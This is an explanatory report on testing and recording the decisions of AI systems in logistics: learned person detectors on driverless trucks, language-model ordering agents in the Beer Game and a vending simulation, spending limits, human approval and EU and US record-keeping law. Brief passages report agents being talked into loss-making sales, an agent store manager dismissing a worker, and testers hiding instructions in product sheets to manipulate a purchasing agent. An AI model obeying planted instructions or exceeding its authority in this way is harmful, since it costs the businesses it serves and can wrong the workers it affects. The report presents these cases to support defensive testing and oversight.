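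The person-detection test shows why a standard written for conventional sensors needs additions for learned ones. Testers place two cylinders in the truck's path, one upright and about as thick as a lower leg, the other lying down and roughly the size of a torso. A laser scanner measures reflected light, so if it detects the upright cylinder, it will usually detect a leg of similar size. A camera network might recognise people but ignore the cylinder, or learn to stop for cylinders but miss someone kneeling in a dark coat. Passing the test is much weaker evidence for the network than for the scanner.

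### A driverless yard truck

A yard truck pulls trailers between parking bays and loading docks at a distribution centre. If the manufacturer builds it for public roads and it falls under vehicle type approval, vehicle law applies. Otherwise it generally falls under the Machinery Regulation, except for any risks it creates on public roads. The example below assumes a truck that never leaves a fenced yard. It has an ordinary laser scanner and a camera system trained to detect people, with its model fixed after training. The figures are illustrative.

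**Operating limits** transfer well and can reduce how much the company has to prove about the camera. If the scanner reliably detects people within 5 metres, a truck travelling at 15 km/h can stop in that distance, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 3 m/s². The scanner can then protect people by itself, and the camera only helps the truck drive smoothly. At 20 km/h the truck needs almost 8 metres to stop, so people's safety depends on the camera, which may then need outside assessment. The higher speed saves 18 seconds on a 300-metre trip. Most operators would do better to accept the slower trip, at least until they have more evidence about the camera.

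Independent assessment is valuable because an outsider may question assumptions that the company has stopped noticing. The company might assume, as ISO 3691-4 does, that everyone in the yard has had safety training. An assessor who spent a morning at the gate would see visiting lorry drivers, some on their first visit, climb out to check their trailers. The assessor might also notice that the truck's sensors don't cover the area behind a long trailer while it reverses. A better camera model would help with neither problem, but the operator could fence off the docks during reversing and give visiting drivers a separate place to park.

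**Data requirements** transfer from aviation if the camera has a safety function. The company could divide the yard's conditions into four kinds of light, three kinds of weather and five postures, including kneeling and lying down, which gives 60 combinations. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent encounters without a miss would support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for one combination, so all 60 would require 180,000 encounters. The company would have to stage many of them, since people seldom lie down in a snowy yard at night. It could also narrow the operating limits, for example by stopping the truck when it snows.

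**Change control** should include rail's practice of adding up small changes. Suppose the company retrains the camera system every month and lets each version's detection rate for people without high-visibility vests drop by up to 0.1 percentage points. After twelve versions, the rate could fall from 99.5% to 98.3%, more than tripling the number of people missed, even though every version passed its comparison with the one before. The company should also compare each new version with the last one an assessor examined. The five-year software log would record which version was running on the day of an accident.

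Only some of the rules on human supervision of machinery carry over to road vehicles. Under the Machinery Regulation, a remote supervisor of an autonomous machine may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate unless the supervisory function is active. It must also carry out its own safety functions when it follows a remote order. Road authorities could usefully adopt this last rule, since it addresses the kind of remote-assistance error that led a Waymo taxi to pass a school bus in Austin.

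### What does not carry over

Several industries set numerical limits for dangerous failures, and a company might hope to meet one with its learned detector.

| Field | Limit | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | A failure that would cause a catastrophe |
| Railways | 10⁻⁹ per operating hour | A technical failure that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident |
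| Driverless industrial trucks | 10⁻⁶ per hour | A dangerous failure of the person-detection system |

Engineers usually calculate these rates from how well the system detects its own faults and how often parts such as sensors, processors and relays fail, which they can measure over many identical units. A learned model's mistakes don't come from parts wearing out or breaking. If the yard truck's camera system misses a kneeling person in a certain light, every copy will miss the same image every time, and a second processor running the same model won't help.

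Suppose the truck meets ten people an hour and the camera misses one in 10,000. The camera then misses someone about once every 1,000 hours, which is a thousand times the limit for industrial trucks. A calculation based only on the hardware could still give a result within the limit, because every part was working when the misses happened. The company needs both the hardware calculation and a separate miss rate from tests with people.

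Aviation software standards assign a level of rigour to the development work, not a failure rate to the program, and much of that rigour consists of tracing code to requirements. For the yard truck, the company can trace a requirement such as "detect a kneeling person at night" to the recordings that represent it, the training run, the exact model version and the test results. If the truck fails to detect someone, engineers can follow those links and may find too few kneeling people in the data, but they will not find a line of code to correct.

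## Testing agents that order, route and negotiate

A supply-chain agent's mistakes can take weeks to cause harm, often at another company, so a test has to track the effects of its decisions for that long, in real or simulated time.

### What can go wrong

Patients can die if a hospital's ordering agent lets insulin run out, so testers should count a shortage of a critical medicine or food as a failure instead of adding it to the total cost.

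An agent that plans transport can endanger road users by overloading a lorry's rear axle, or by setting a round that the driver can finish on time only by speeding. A purchasing agent might pay a fraudulent invoice that lists a changed bank account, or place an order that nobody approved.

Problems can also spread between firms. Each firm's orders are its supplier's demand, so an agent that overreacts to a small change in sales passes a larger change up the supply chain.

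### The bullwhip effect

In the bullwhip effect, swings in orders grow as the orders pass from shops to wholesalers and factories. This can happen even if every firm behaves sensibly.

Suppose a shop sells about 100 cases a week and deliveries take two weeks. Its agent forecasts weekly sales as the average of the last five weeks, and keeps two weeks of forecast sales in stock or on order. One week the shop sells 110 cases. The average rises by 2 and the stock target by 4, so the agent orders 114 cases, 110 to replace those sold and 4 to meet the new target. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, and the agent orders only 96. The agent's orders varied by 18 cases in response to a 10-case change in sales.

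With a lead time of L periods and an average over p periods, this rule gives

order = (1 + L/p) × latest demand − (L/p) × demand p periods earlier

If demand in one period doesn't depend on demand in another, the variance of the orders is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times the variance of demand. Multiplying out gives the lower bound that Frank Chen, David Simchi-Levi and colleagues published in 2000:

variance of orders / variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

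For L = 2 and p = 5, this is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. Safety stock that changes with recent forecast errors raises the ratio. If four firms in a row each apply the rule to the orders they receive, the last firm's orders vary at least 20 times as much as customers' demand. If all four can see the shop's sales, the minimum falls to about 9 times.

A tester can use 2.12 as a benchmark for an agent with the same lead time. To score the agent, the tester runs it on past demand and divides the variance of its orders by the variance of demand. An agent that scores 5 amplifies variance more than twice as much as a five-week average would. A lower score is usually better, but an agent that orders 100 cases every week scores zero and will leave the shelves empty when demand rises. The tester should report both the ratio and the shortages.

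### Language models in the Beer Game

The Beer Game is a classroom exercise from the 1960s that demonstrates the bullwhip effect. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides once a week how many cases of beer to order. They cannot talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. Together, the players try to keep the total cost low.

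Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players with language models. Customers bought four cases a week for four weeks, then eight a week. Each model played the same game 30 times, and the researchers compared the results with those of student teams at Georgia Tech.

Over 20 weeks, the students' average cost was $3,207. The best model, Qwen-3 4B, averaged $728. With a spending limit and live customer demand, it averaged $652, or 80% less than the students' average, which is the saving the paper highlights. The paper's text and results table name different versions of Qwen for these figures.

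The comparison with the students' average favours the models, because a few very costly games raise that average, even though the researchers excluded one team that spent $208,920. The median team spent $1,735 and the best team $696. The best AI set-up spent about 62% less than the median team. GPT-5 mini without any help averaged $2,142, which is a third less than the students' average but more than the median team spent.

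The researchers used a 25-week game to study reliability. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation of the cost divided by the average cost.

| Decision-maker, 25 weeks | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
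| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

Only six student teams with usable results played this longer version. Their costs average $6,239, not the $6,739 printed in the paper. The best team spent $1,583, almost exactly Qwen's average.

Only the model's own choices varied between its 30 runs. Long and colleagues showed this more clearly in another test, in which customers bought four cases every week. The retailer's orders varied little from run to run, but the variation was greater closer to the factory and grew over time. The researchers call this agent bullwhip.

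They explain it with a simplified model. Suppose each agent's stock target varies at random, with a standard deviation of one case. A target that is one case too high adds a case to this week's order and takes one off next week's, so the variance of the retailer's orders is 2. Each firm further up multiplies the variance it receives by at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

and adds 2 of its own. Here λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest order, and θ is the number of weeks of demand that the stock target covers. With λ = 0.2 and θ = 3, Γ is 2.6. The variance of the factory's orders is then at least 56, a standard deviation of about 7.5 cases, although customers buy the same amount every week.

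Asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't solve the problem. The researchers conclude that the model had no stable rule for managing stock, so more samples repeated the same poor reasoning.

Further training worked much better. The researchers had Qwen play groups of simulated games with random demand, compared the costs within each group, and adjusted the model to make the cheaper decisions more likely. One model played all four roles, so it learned from every position in the supply chain. The average cost fell by 40% and the highest cost by 52%.

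When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each firm, using only that firm's costs, the models performed worse than with no training. Companies that buy from one another seldom pool their data, so the successful version would be hard to copy in many real supply chains. The final test also used only one demand pattern, with no lost deliveries or failed suppliers.

### Why a good average is not enough

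A company goes through each year only once, so it cannot average a disastrous run with 29 good ones. Suppose one agent costs $1,000 in every run, while another costs $800 in 29 runs and $5,000 in the last. The second has the lower average cost, $940, but a hospital would be wise to choose the first. The average also doesn't show what went wrong. The Beer Game charges a dollar a week for each missing case, so a shortage of insulin would count the same as a shortage of beer.

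Thirty runs are too few to rule out a rare disaster. If all 30 are clean, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence only that the disaster rate is below about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 clean runs.

### A simulated vending business

The models in the Beer Game were well behind the best ones available in late 2026. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder task. Each model managed 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, choosing among 1,372 products, setting prices, ordering stock and paying for every visit to refill a machine. The researchers ran each of five models three times and compared them with a program that uses standard stock-control formulas.

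The conventional program started with 40,000 yuan and finished with 211,000. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and beat the program in all three runs. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their 12 runs beat the program. Kimi K3's results varied by 45.6% of its average. A newer model can outperform good formulas, but a company can't assume that its own model will.

Some of the mistakes were basic. Kimi K3 bought 80 more units of a product when 2,158 were already in the warehouse. GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests to send out stock that didn't exist, corrected the error, and repeated the same requests five days later. A tester who looked only at wasted stock would have ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, but its machines stood empty on a quarter of machine-days.

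### Agents in real businesses

There is less evidence from real operation. JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, gave its planners an assistant that collects data and drafts sales and stock plans. In *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025) report that weekly analysis took about 40% less time and that the rate at which stock was available to fill orders rose by 2–3%. They describe no control group, so a calmer season or another change at the company could explain part of the improvement.

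Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop lost money at first, and employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The Decoder reports that the shop made a profit with newer models, but that people could still manipulate the agent and it still made legal errors.

Luna, an agent that manages a real shop in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had lost track of a policy it had written. A rule that exists only in an agent's notes is therefore a weak safeguard.

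In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bargained over employees' belongings without asking the owners to approve each deal. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but people exchanged goods in only one. Other companies could use the same design to see how much a result depends on chance, without anyone giving up belongings in the extra runs.

### Tests before release

A group of hospitals that wants an agent to order 2,000 medicines can start by testing the agent on last year's data, replayed week by week without showing it later weeks. The testers should use prescriptions to estimate what patients needed, because pharmacy records show only what the hospitals dispensed, and that falls to zero when a medicine runs out. They should also prefer data from after the model's training, because a model that has read about the shortages of 2020 could do well in a replay of that year without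 being good at forecasting.

A replay cannot show how suppliers would have reacted to different orders, so the hospitals also need a simulator. Shi and colleagues tested theirs against eight weeks of real sales not used to build it. Its total sales were within 0.7% of the real total, but its weekly figures for single machines were off by 47% of sales, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeated the average of the previous four weeks. Such a simulator can help compare agents across a network, but it predicts poorly whether one machine or ward will run out.

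The testers can then add disruptions, such as a supplier closing for two weeks, an order disappearing, flu doubling the demand for one medicine, or the stock count freezing. They can also have a supplier switch from boxes of 10 to boxes of 100, to test whether the agent reads the units. The hospitals should set the pass mark beforehand, for example that no critical medicine runs out when one supplier fails. They should run each disruption a few hundred times and report the worst run, the share of runs with a shortage, and the variance ratio.

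Some testers of a purchasing agent should play dishonest suppliers. They might claim that a manager has already approved a higher price, invent a rival buyer, or hide an instruction to the agent in a product sheet. The 3/n rule is of little use here because it assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, while a fraudster keeps trying until something works and then repeats it.

Next, the agent can run in parallel with the human planners, proposing orders that nobody sends. The planners should decide before they see its proposals, or their orders will drift towards the agent's. When the two sets of orders differ widely, someone should find out why. However, the stock that the agent sees each week results from the planners' orders, so it never has to deal with its own mistakes. The testers should also simulate the stock levels that its proposals would have produced.

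A company can test a route planner by comparing its planned arrival times with the drivers' actual ones. A separate program should calculate axle loads and driving hours and reject any plan that breaks a limit.

### Limits on authority and staged release

Ordinary software outside the model should enforce the agent's limits, so that a persuasive message cannot change them. The amounts below are illustrative.

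| Limit | Example | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | A buyer must approve any order above twice the usual size | An outbreak may require more at night, when no buyer is on duty |
| Spending | £20,000 a week per supplier, counting all orders together | The agent can still waste money below the limit |
| Payment | Registered accounts only, and a person confirms any change by telephone | A registered supplier can still overcharge |
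| Minimum stock | An alarm when a critical medicine falls below two weeks' supply | The stock record may be wrong |

The spending limit counts all orders together because an agent could otherwise split one large order into several small ones. In the 20-week Beer Game, a budget reduced average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen. In the study's main test of limits, the cap was twice the total customer demand, which no real company knows beforehand. A cap that is too tight can cause a shortage, so an order above it should go to a person quickly instead of failing.

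The hospitals could begin with one pharmacy and products that are easy to replace, such as bandages. Each stage should last several delivery cycles, since an ordering mistake may take weeks to empty a shelf. They should decide in advance what would end the trial, and keep the old ordering program and people who know how to use it. Even then, they cannot reverse a mistake as quickly as a taxi company can restore an earlier driving model, because an excessive order already on a ship will still arrive.

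Starbucks scrapped an AI stock-counting tool after a full national rollout, according to *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* (Stanciuc, 2026). An error in such a tool could spread further if an ordering agent relied on its counts, so a company should introduce the tool and the agent separately.

### Who makes the final decision

A company can let the language model choose the order, or use it only to prepare inputs for an optimiser, a program that calculates the best order from a mathematical model of the business. *Reliable LLM-Powered Decision Engines for Large-Scale Supply Chain Operations* (Jingar, 2026) describes the second design. The language model reads reports and fills in a fixed template with priorities and constraints, such as "avoid route A". Fixed rules turn these into numbers. If a number falls outside its set range, the system rejects it and either queries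 the model again or uses a cautious default. The optimiser then makes the decision, and a filter removes actions that carry too much risk.

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, compared four ways of dividing the work between the model Gemini 3 Flash and a standard stock formula in 1,320 simulated cases. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand with no stock left over. In a third of the cases, delivery times were unpredictable and one in four orders never arrived.

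| Design | All cases | Unpredictable or lost deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.353 |
| Formula proposes, model decides | 0.538 | 0.385 |
| Model sets inputs, formula decides | 0.501 | 0.218 |

When deliveries arrived on schedule, the best design had the language model set the formula's inputs. On real clothing sales, this design scored 0.537, against 0.525 when the model made the final decision. The model's forecast could account for swimwear selling in summer, and the formula turned that forecast into an exact order.

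The ranking reversed when deliveries were lost, because the formula counts everything on order as stock that will arrive. If 200 boxes disappear, it keeps counting them and holds 200 too few from then on. The language model could work out that an order was lost and replace it. A company could get much of this benefit by letting the model mark an order as lost, subject to a check with the supplier, and leaving the calculation to the formula.

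A model that decides alone also adjusts little to the cost of a shortage. Baek and colleagues varied that cost from equal to the cost of holding stock to 19 times as much. Across that range, the share of periods with stock left over rose from 47% to 60% with the formula, but only from 74% to 76% with the model alone. This is a serious weakness because a hospital, for example, needs its agent to guard against running out of insulin more than running out of bandages.

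Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, found a larger advantage for optimisers. Their system questioned a simulated shop manager, filled in a table of costs and delivery times, and passed it to an optimiser. This produced costs 32.1% lower than when GPT-4o questioned the manager and made the decisions itself. Giving GPT-4o perfect information did not help, so its difficulty was with the calculation. They conclude that better prompts cannot close the gap, but GPT-4o is an old model, and GPT-6.1 Sol's results in the vending simulation suggest that newer models may do better.

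A company that lets the language model decide on orders gives up consistency and much of its ability to check the reasoning behind them, but the agent can respond to events that nobody built into a formula. An optimiser can give the same order every time for the same inputs, and engineers can test its calculation separately. If the language model enters a demand of 1,000 instead of 100, though, the optimiser will calculate an order for the wrong demand, so the company has to check the inputs as well as the final order. For medicines, the optimiser is the better default, with unusual cases going to a person.

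People can improve the results of either design. Baek and colleagues also had 69 participants play three of the cases in a classroom. Participants who saw the formula's proposal and the model's advice before placing each order scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the model using the formula without a person. Participants who could only give the model general guidance every four periods scored 0.464, so occasional guidance was no substitute for having a person decide each order.

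*Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) includes such an approval step in a trial system for a supermarket chain, where a manager must confirm supplier orders and restocking plans before they take effect. This is harder to sustain at scale. If a chain's agent proposes 20,000 orders a day and managers spend ten seconds on each, checking takes about 56 hours a day. The managers would soon approve most orders unread. They would do better to examine the few hundred that are unusually large, involve critical products or differ most from the formula's proposal, along with a small random sample of the rest.

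## Recording and explaining what a supply-chain agent decides

A buyer usually has no duty to explain an ordinary stock order. If a hospital's agent orders 60 boxes of syringes instead of 70, the hospital must keep the invoice for its accounts, but neither the supplier nor an inspector has a general right to know why the agent chose 60. The duties depend mainly on whom a decision affects, and the strictest protect people whose work or income depends on software.

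| Decision | Record the law requires | Explanation the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery platform suspends a courier (EU) | No set format | Written reasons by the day the suspension starts |
| Software allocates shifts by workers' behaviour (EU, from December 2027) | Logs for at least six months | On request, if the decision seriously affects the worker |
| Software sets a warehouse quota (California) | The worker's speed data for 90 days, if the employer collects them | A written description of the quota |
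| Software controls traffic as a safety component (EU, from December 2027) | Logs for at least six months | None to individuals |
| An agent buys or ships food, medicines or dangerous goods | Where the goods came from and went, or what the load contains | None |
| An agent reorders ordinary stock | Invoices and accounts | None |

### Couriers and drivers who work through apps

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The EU's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) sets out what the companies behind those apps must tell them. It covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, such as food delivery. It would not normally cover a supermarket that rosters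 its own warehouse staff.

Suppose a delivery app's software flags a courier for possible fraud because her phone's location jumped across the city. Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend her account. The company must give her written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. She can discuss them with a contact person who has the training and authority to explain the decision. She can also ask for a review, and the company must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks.

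To meet these deadlines, the company needs a record that already links the suspension to the location data, the software version and the person who decided. The directive lets courts order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, but it doesn't specify what the record must contain.

If the suspension infringed the courier's rights, the company must correct it within two weeks of deciding to suspend her. Read literally, this deadline can pass before the company has to answer her. If she asks for a review on day 10, the company has until day 24 to reply, but the correction was due by day 14. A careful company would therefore check suspensions without waiting for complaints.

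Couriers also have a right to general information about the software by their first working day, including the main parameters behind automated decisions and their relative importance. Relative importance is easy to state for a formula with fixed weights. For a learned allocator, the company would have to measure it, for example by changing one parameter at a time in past cases and counting how many allocations change.

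The directive also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years and to involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. The staff who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the company may not punish them for doing so. Data-protection authorities enforce most of these rules and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

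Most couriers can't rely on these rights yet. A directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until it is part of national law. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write this one into their laws, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. In Germany, the upper house was still calling for a draft bill in the autumn (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*).

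Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that unions also fear some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protection. Under its own terms, the directive is not a valid ground for reducing platform workers' existing general level of protection, but somebody would have to prove such a reduction.

Subcontracting could make the records harder to use. If a courier works for a small firm that supplies riders to a platform, her contract is with the firm, but the platform keeps the data. The directive requires countries to give her the same protection as a courier who contracts directly with the platform, but the firm can explain a suspension only if the platform gives it the relevant part of the log.

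### The right to an explanation under data-protection law

EU data-protection law already applies throughout the EU and covers many more companies than the directive. It gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a woman in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy.

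The court held that she had a right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that for profiling like this, the company might tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

The same approach would suit a shift allocator. Suppose a haulage company's software gives Saturday shifts to drivers who score at least 80, and the score is 0.6 times punctuality plus 0.4 times the share of jobs the driver accepts. A driver with 90% punctuality and 60% acceptance scores 54 + 24 = 78. The company could tell her that she would have got the shift with an acceptance rate of 65%, since the formula alone would mean little to many drivers.

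The explanation must also describe the procedure "actually applied". The credit company had told the woman that it gave equal weight to certain data about her, and the information it supplied suggested that she was creditworthy, although its actual assessment had found that she wasn't. The court held that the company had to explain how it had reached the actual result. A readable explanation that doesn't match the decision therefore doesn't satisfy the law.

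The company had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that claims this must show the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. A haulier could protect its allocation method from competitors, but it would still have to show the method to the authority or the court.

Companies often buy such scores from other firms. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A firm that sells reliability scores for drivers could therefore owe those drivers an explanation, even though a haulier decides whom to hire.

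The main limit on this right is the word "solely". The right may not apply if a dispatcher really examines each allocation and can change it. For app workers, the Platform Work Directive also covers decisions that software merely supports.

### Court cases on delivery and ride-hailing

Courts have already examined how much human involvement is enough. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber said that staff had reviewed the fraud signals before it deactivated drivers' accounts. The court found that human involvement in several cases was little more than symbolic, and it ordered the companies to disclose more about their automated decisions. A log could help settle this kind of dispute by recording what the reviewer opened and changed, and how often they rejected the software's proposal.

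Even a perfect log would not have revealed the fault that a Bologna court found in Deliveroo's software for ranking riders. The software ranked riders partly by how reliably they turned up for booked shifts, and riders with a better ranking could book the next week's shifts earlier. It treated a late cancellation the same way whether the rider had overslept, fallen ill or gone on strike. In December 2020 the court ruled that this discriminated against riders who exercised their right to strike.

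The ranking could have been calculated correctly for every rider, so an auditor who only recalculated it would have found nothing wrong. The fault was that the software did not use some of the information it needed. The haulage company in the earlier example might have the same problem if the driver had refused jobs because she was ill. An auditor of a work allocator therefore needs to check what information the allocator ignores and, where the law allows the use of such data, compare the results for groups such as carers, disabled workers and union members.

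### Warehouse quotas in the United States

American states have regulated warehouse software by setting rules for quotas, which specify how much work a worker must do in a given time. Since 2022 California has required large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of each quota and of any penalty for missing it. The law bars quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the toilet. A worker who believes a quota does this can request the description and up to 90 days of their own speed data.

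New York has had a similar law since 2023. It also lets workers request combined speed data for similar employees at the same site, which helps them see whether the software treats them differently. Minnesota, Washington and Oregon also have such laws.

A changing target is harder to describe than a fixed one. In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million over missing quota descriptions at two warehouses. Amazon denied using fixed quotas, said it compared workers with their peers, and appealed. A worker whose target depends on colleagues' speed cannot know it in advance, so the commissioner had good reason to treat the comparison as a quota. An employer with such a system should at least record the target that applied in each hour and the group of workers the software used to calculate it.

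Under these laws, workers learn their target but not why the software set it. The missing explanation matters less than it might seem, because a worker does not need to know how the software arrived at 300 items an hour to show that this target leaves no time for a break.

### The AI Act's rules for work allocation and road traffic

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, including software that allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. The haulage company's scoring system would probably qualify as high-risk, but a planner that assigns parcels only by address and van capacity probably would not, unless it has another high-risk use.

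The Act also treats AI safety components in the management and operation of road traffic as high-risk, such as software that closes a tunnel lane when it detects a stopped vehicle. This category concerns infrastructure, while the Act leaves self-driving vehicles mostly to vehicle law.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the company using the system to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

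The Act specifies minimum log entries only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. For other systems, the log must help people identify risks and monitor operation, but the Act doesn't list the entries required. One supplier might therefore record every driver's inputs and another only the final rota, so a buyer should specify in the contract what the log must record.

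Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a company relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly and adversely affects them. The company must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article excludes road-traffic systems, so a driver delayed by a tunnel lane closure cannot use it. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

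The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of these duties, and those for work allocation and road traffic now apply from 2 December 2027. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the rules on logs and on which systems count as high-risk. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so a worker could argue that its right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, when most of the Act took effect. An employer seems to have the stronger argument, that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

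One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A company designing its logs now has no harmonised standard for logging to follow and may have to change them later.

The 2026 amendments also affect who can inspect the records. If the same company develops a general-purpose model and the allocation system built on it, the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises that system. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the office can demand access and explanations, order a company to keep all the necessary data and documents, and appoint independent auditors. National authorities remain responsible for road-traffic systems.

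### Tracing food, medicines and dangerous goods

Rules on goods require companies to find a product quickly or know what a load contains. They apply equally whether a person or an agent placed the order.

EU food businesses must be able to identify who supplied each food and which businesses received it, a requirement often called "one step back, one step forward". If an agent switches flour suppliers, the bakery must be able to tell which supplier delivered which flour, but it doesn't have to explain why the agent switched. American rules go further for listed foods such as leafy greens and soft cheeses, requiring companies to link lot codes to events such as packing and shipping. The authorities have postponed enforcement of these rules until July 2028.

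Most packs of prescription medicine in the EU carry a unique code, which a pharmacy checks against a database before dispensing the medicine. Wholesalers must keep their purchase and sales records for five years.

European road rules for dangerous goods require a transport document that identifies each substance by its UN number, name and hazard class. The sender and the carrier must keep a copy for at least three months.

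Agents can break these links by misreading a document. *Agentic AI Sustainability Assessment for Supply Chain Document Insights* (Gosmar, Pallotta and Zenezini, 2025) describes software that extracts data from nearly 80 types of document, including invoices and shipping notices, and uses 5,000 documents a day as its example. If such software misread the batch number on one document in 1,000, it would create five false records a day. During a recall, the company might leave contaminated food on the shelf and destroy good food instead. It can prevent most of these mistakes by comparing the extracted number with the barcode on the goods.

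### A record of one purchase

The law lets a company decide most of what it records about an ordinary purchase, but the company still needs a record to correct mistakes. Suppose a hospital's agent checks the stock of syringes every four weeks and orders enough to restore five weeks' supply.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Four-weekly review, Monday 9 November, 06:08 |
| Inputs | 4,000 syringes in stock, none on order, forecast use of 2,000 a week |
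| Versions | Model release of 2 October, instructions version 31, hospital catalogue of 1 October |
| Tools called | Stock database and supplier's price list, with both replies stored in full |
| Proposed order | 6,000 syringes, as 60 boxes of 100, for £252 |
| Limits checked | Registered supplier, quantity and spending all within limits |
| Approver | A buyer, four seconds after opening the order |
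| Outcome | 60 boxes arrived on 12 November, and the software added 6,000 syringes to stock |

The record should include the full text the model received, because a summary might omit the detail that caused a mistake. It should also include reviews that ended without an order, since an agent can cause a shortage by doing nothing. Ordinary software should write the record as each step happens, and the agent should have no permission to edit it.

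The four seconds the buyer spent on the order are useful evidence that nobody really checked it. They are also data about a worker's performance, so the hospital should limit who can see them and tell its buyers that it records them.

Six months would often be too short to keep such a record, because a dispute with a supplier can start later. The hospital could keep purchase records for as long as it keeps its invoices and delete the buyer's personal details sooner.

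### Tracing an error through the record

On Thursday 3 December the shelf is empty, although the stock database shows 3,000 syringes. An auditor starts by checking a remaining box from the last delivery and finds 50 syringes instead of 100, so the hospital received 3,000 syringes in November, not 6,000. With the 4,000 already in stock, it had 7,000, enough for three and a half weeks.

The auditor then checks where the agent got the figure of 100 syringes a box. It came from the hospital's catalogue, which was out of date. The agent had read the correct figure, 50, in the supplier's price list a minute before ordering.

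To find out why, the auditor reruns the decision with the stored inputs and the same model release, repeating it 20 times because the model's answers can vary. The agent orders 60 boxes every time. When the auditor corrects only the catalogue, the agent orders 120 every time. The auditor then finds a new line in version 31 of the instructions that tells the agent to take pack sizes from the catalogue. With that line removed and the original catalogue restored, the agent orders 120 boxes in 18 of 20 runs. The new line caused most of the problem, but the agent is also somewhat unreliable when two documents disagree.

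None of the limits could have stopped the order, because they only blocked orders that were too large. The price was a clue, since the same number of boxes had previously cost about twice as much. The hospital should calculate the pack size in ordinary software, count a few boxes on arrival, and send any order with an unusually low price to a buyer.

Finally, the auditor searches for every order under version 31 in which the two pack sizes differ, and finds 11. One is for catheters due the following Tuesday, so the hospital can correct it before another shelf runs empty.

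This investigation requires running the old model. If the hospital rented the model and the supplier has since withdrawn it, the auditor can still compare the stored documents but can't test which of them changed the decision. The hospital should therefore ask the supplier to keep each release available for a fixed period after replacing it.

### How much a random sample can show

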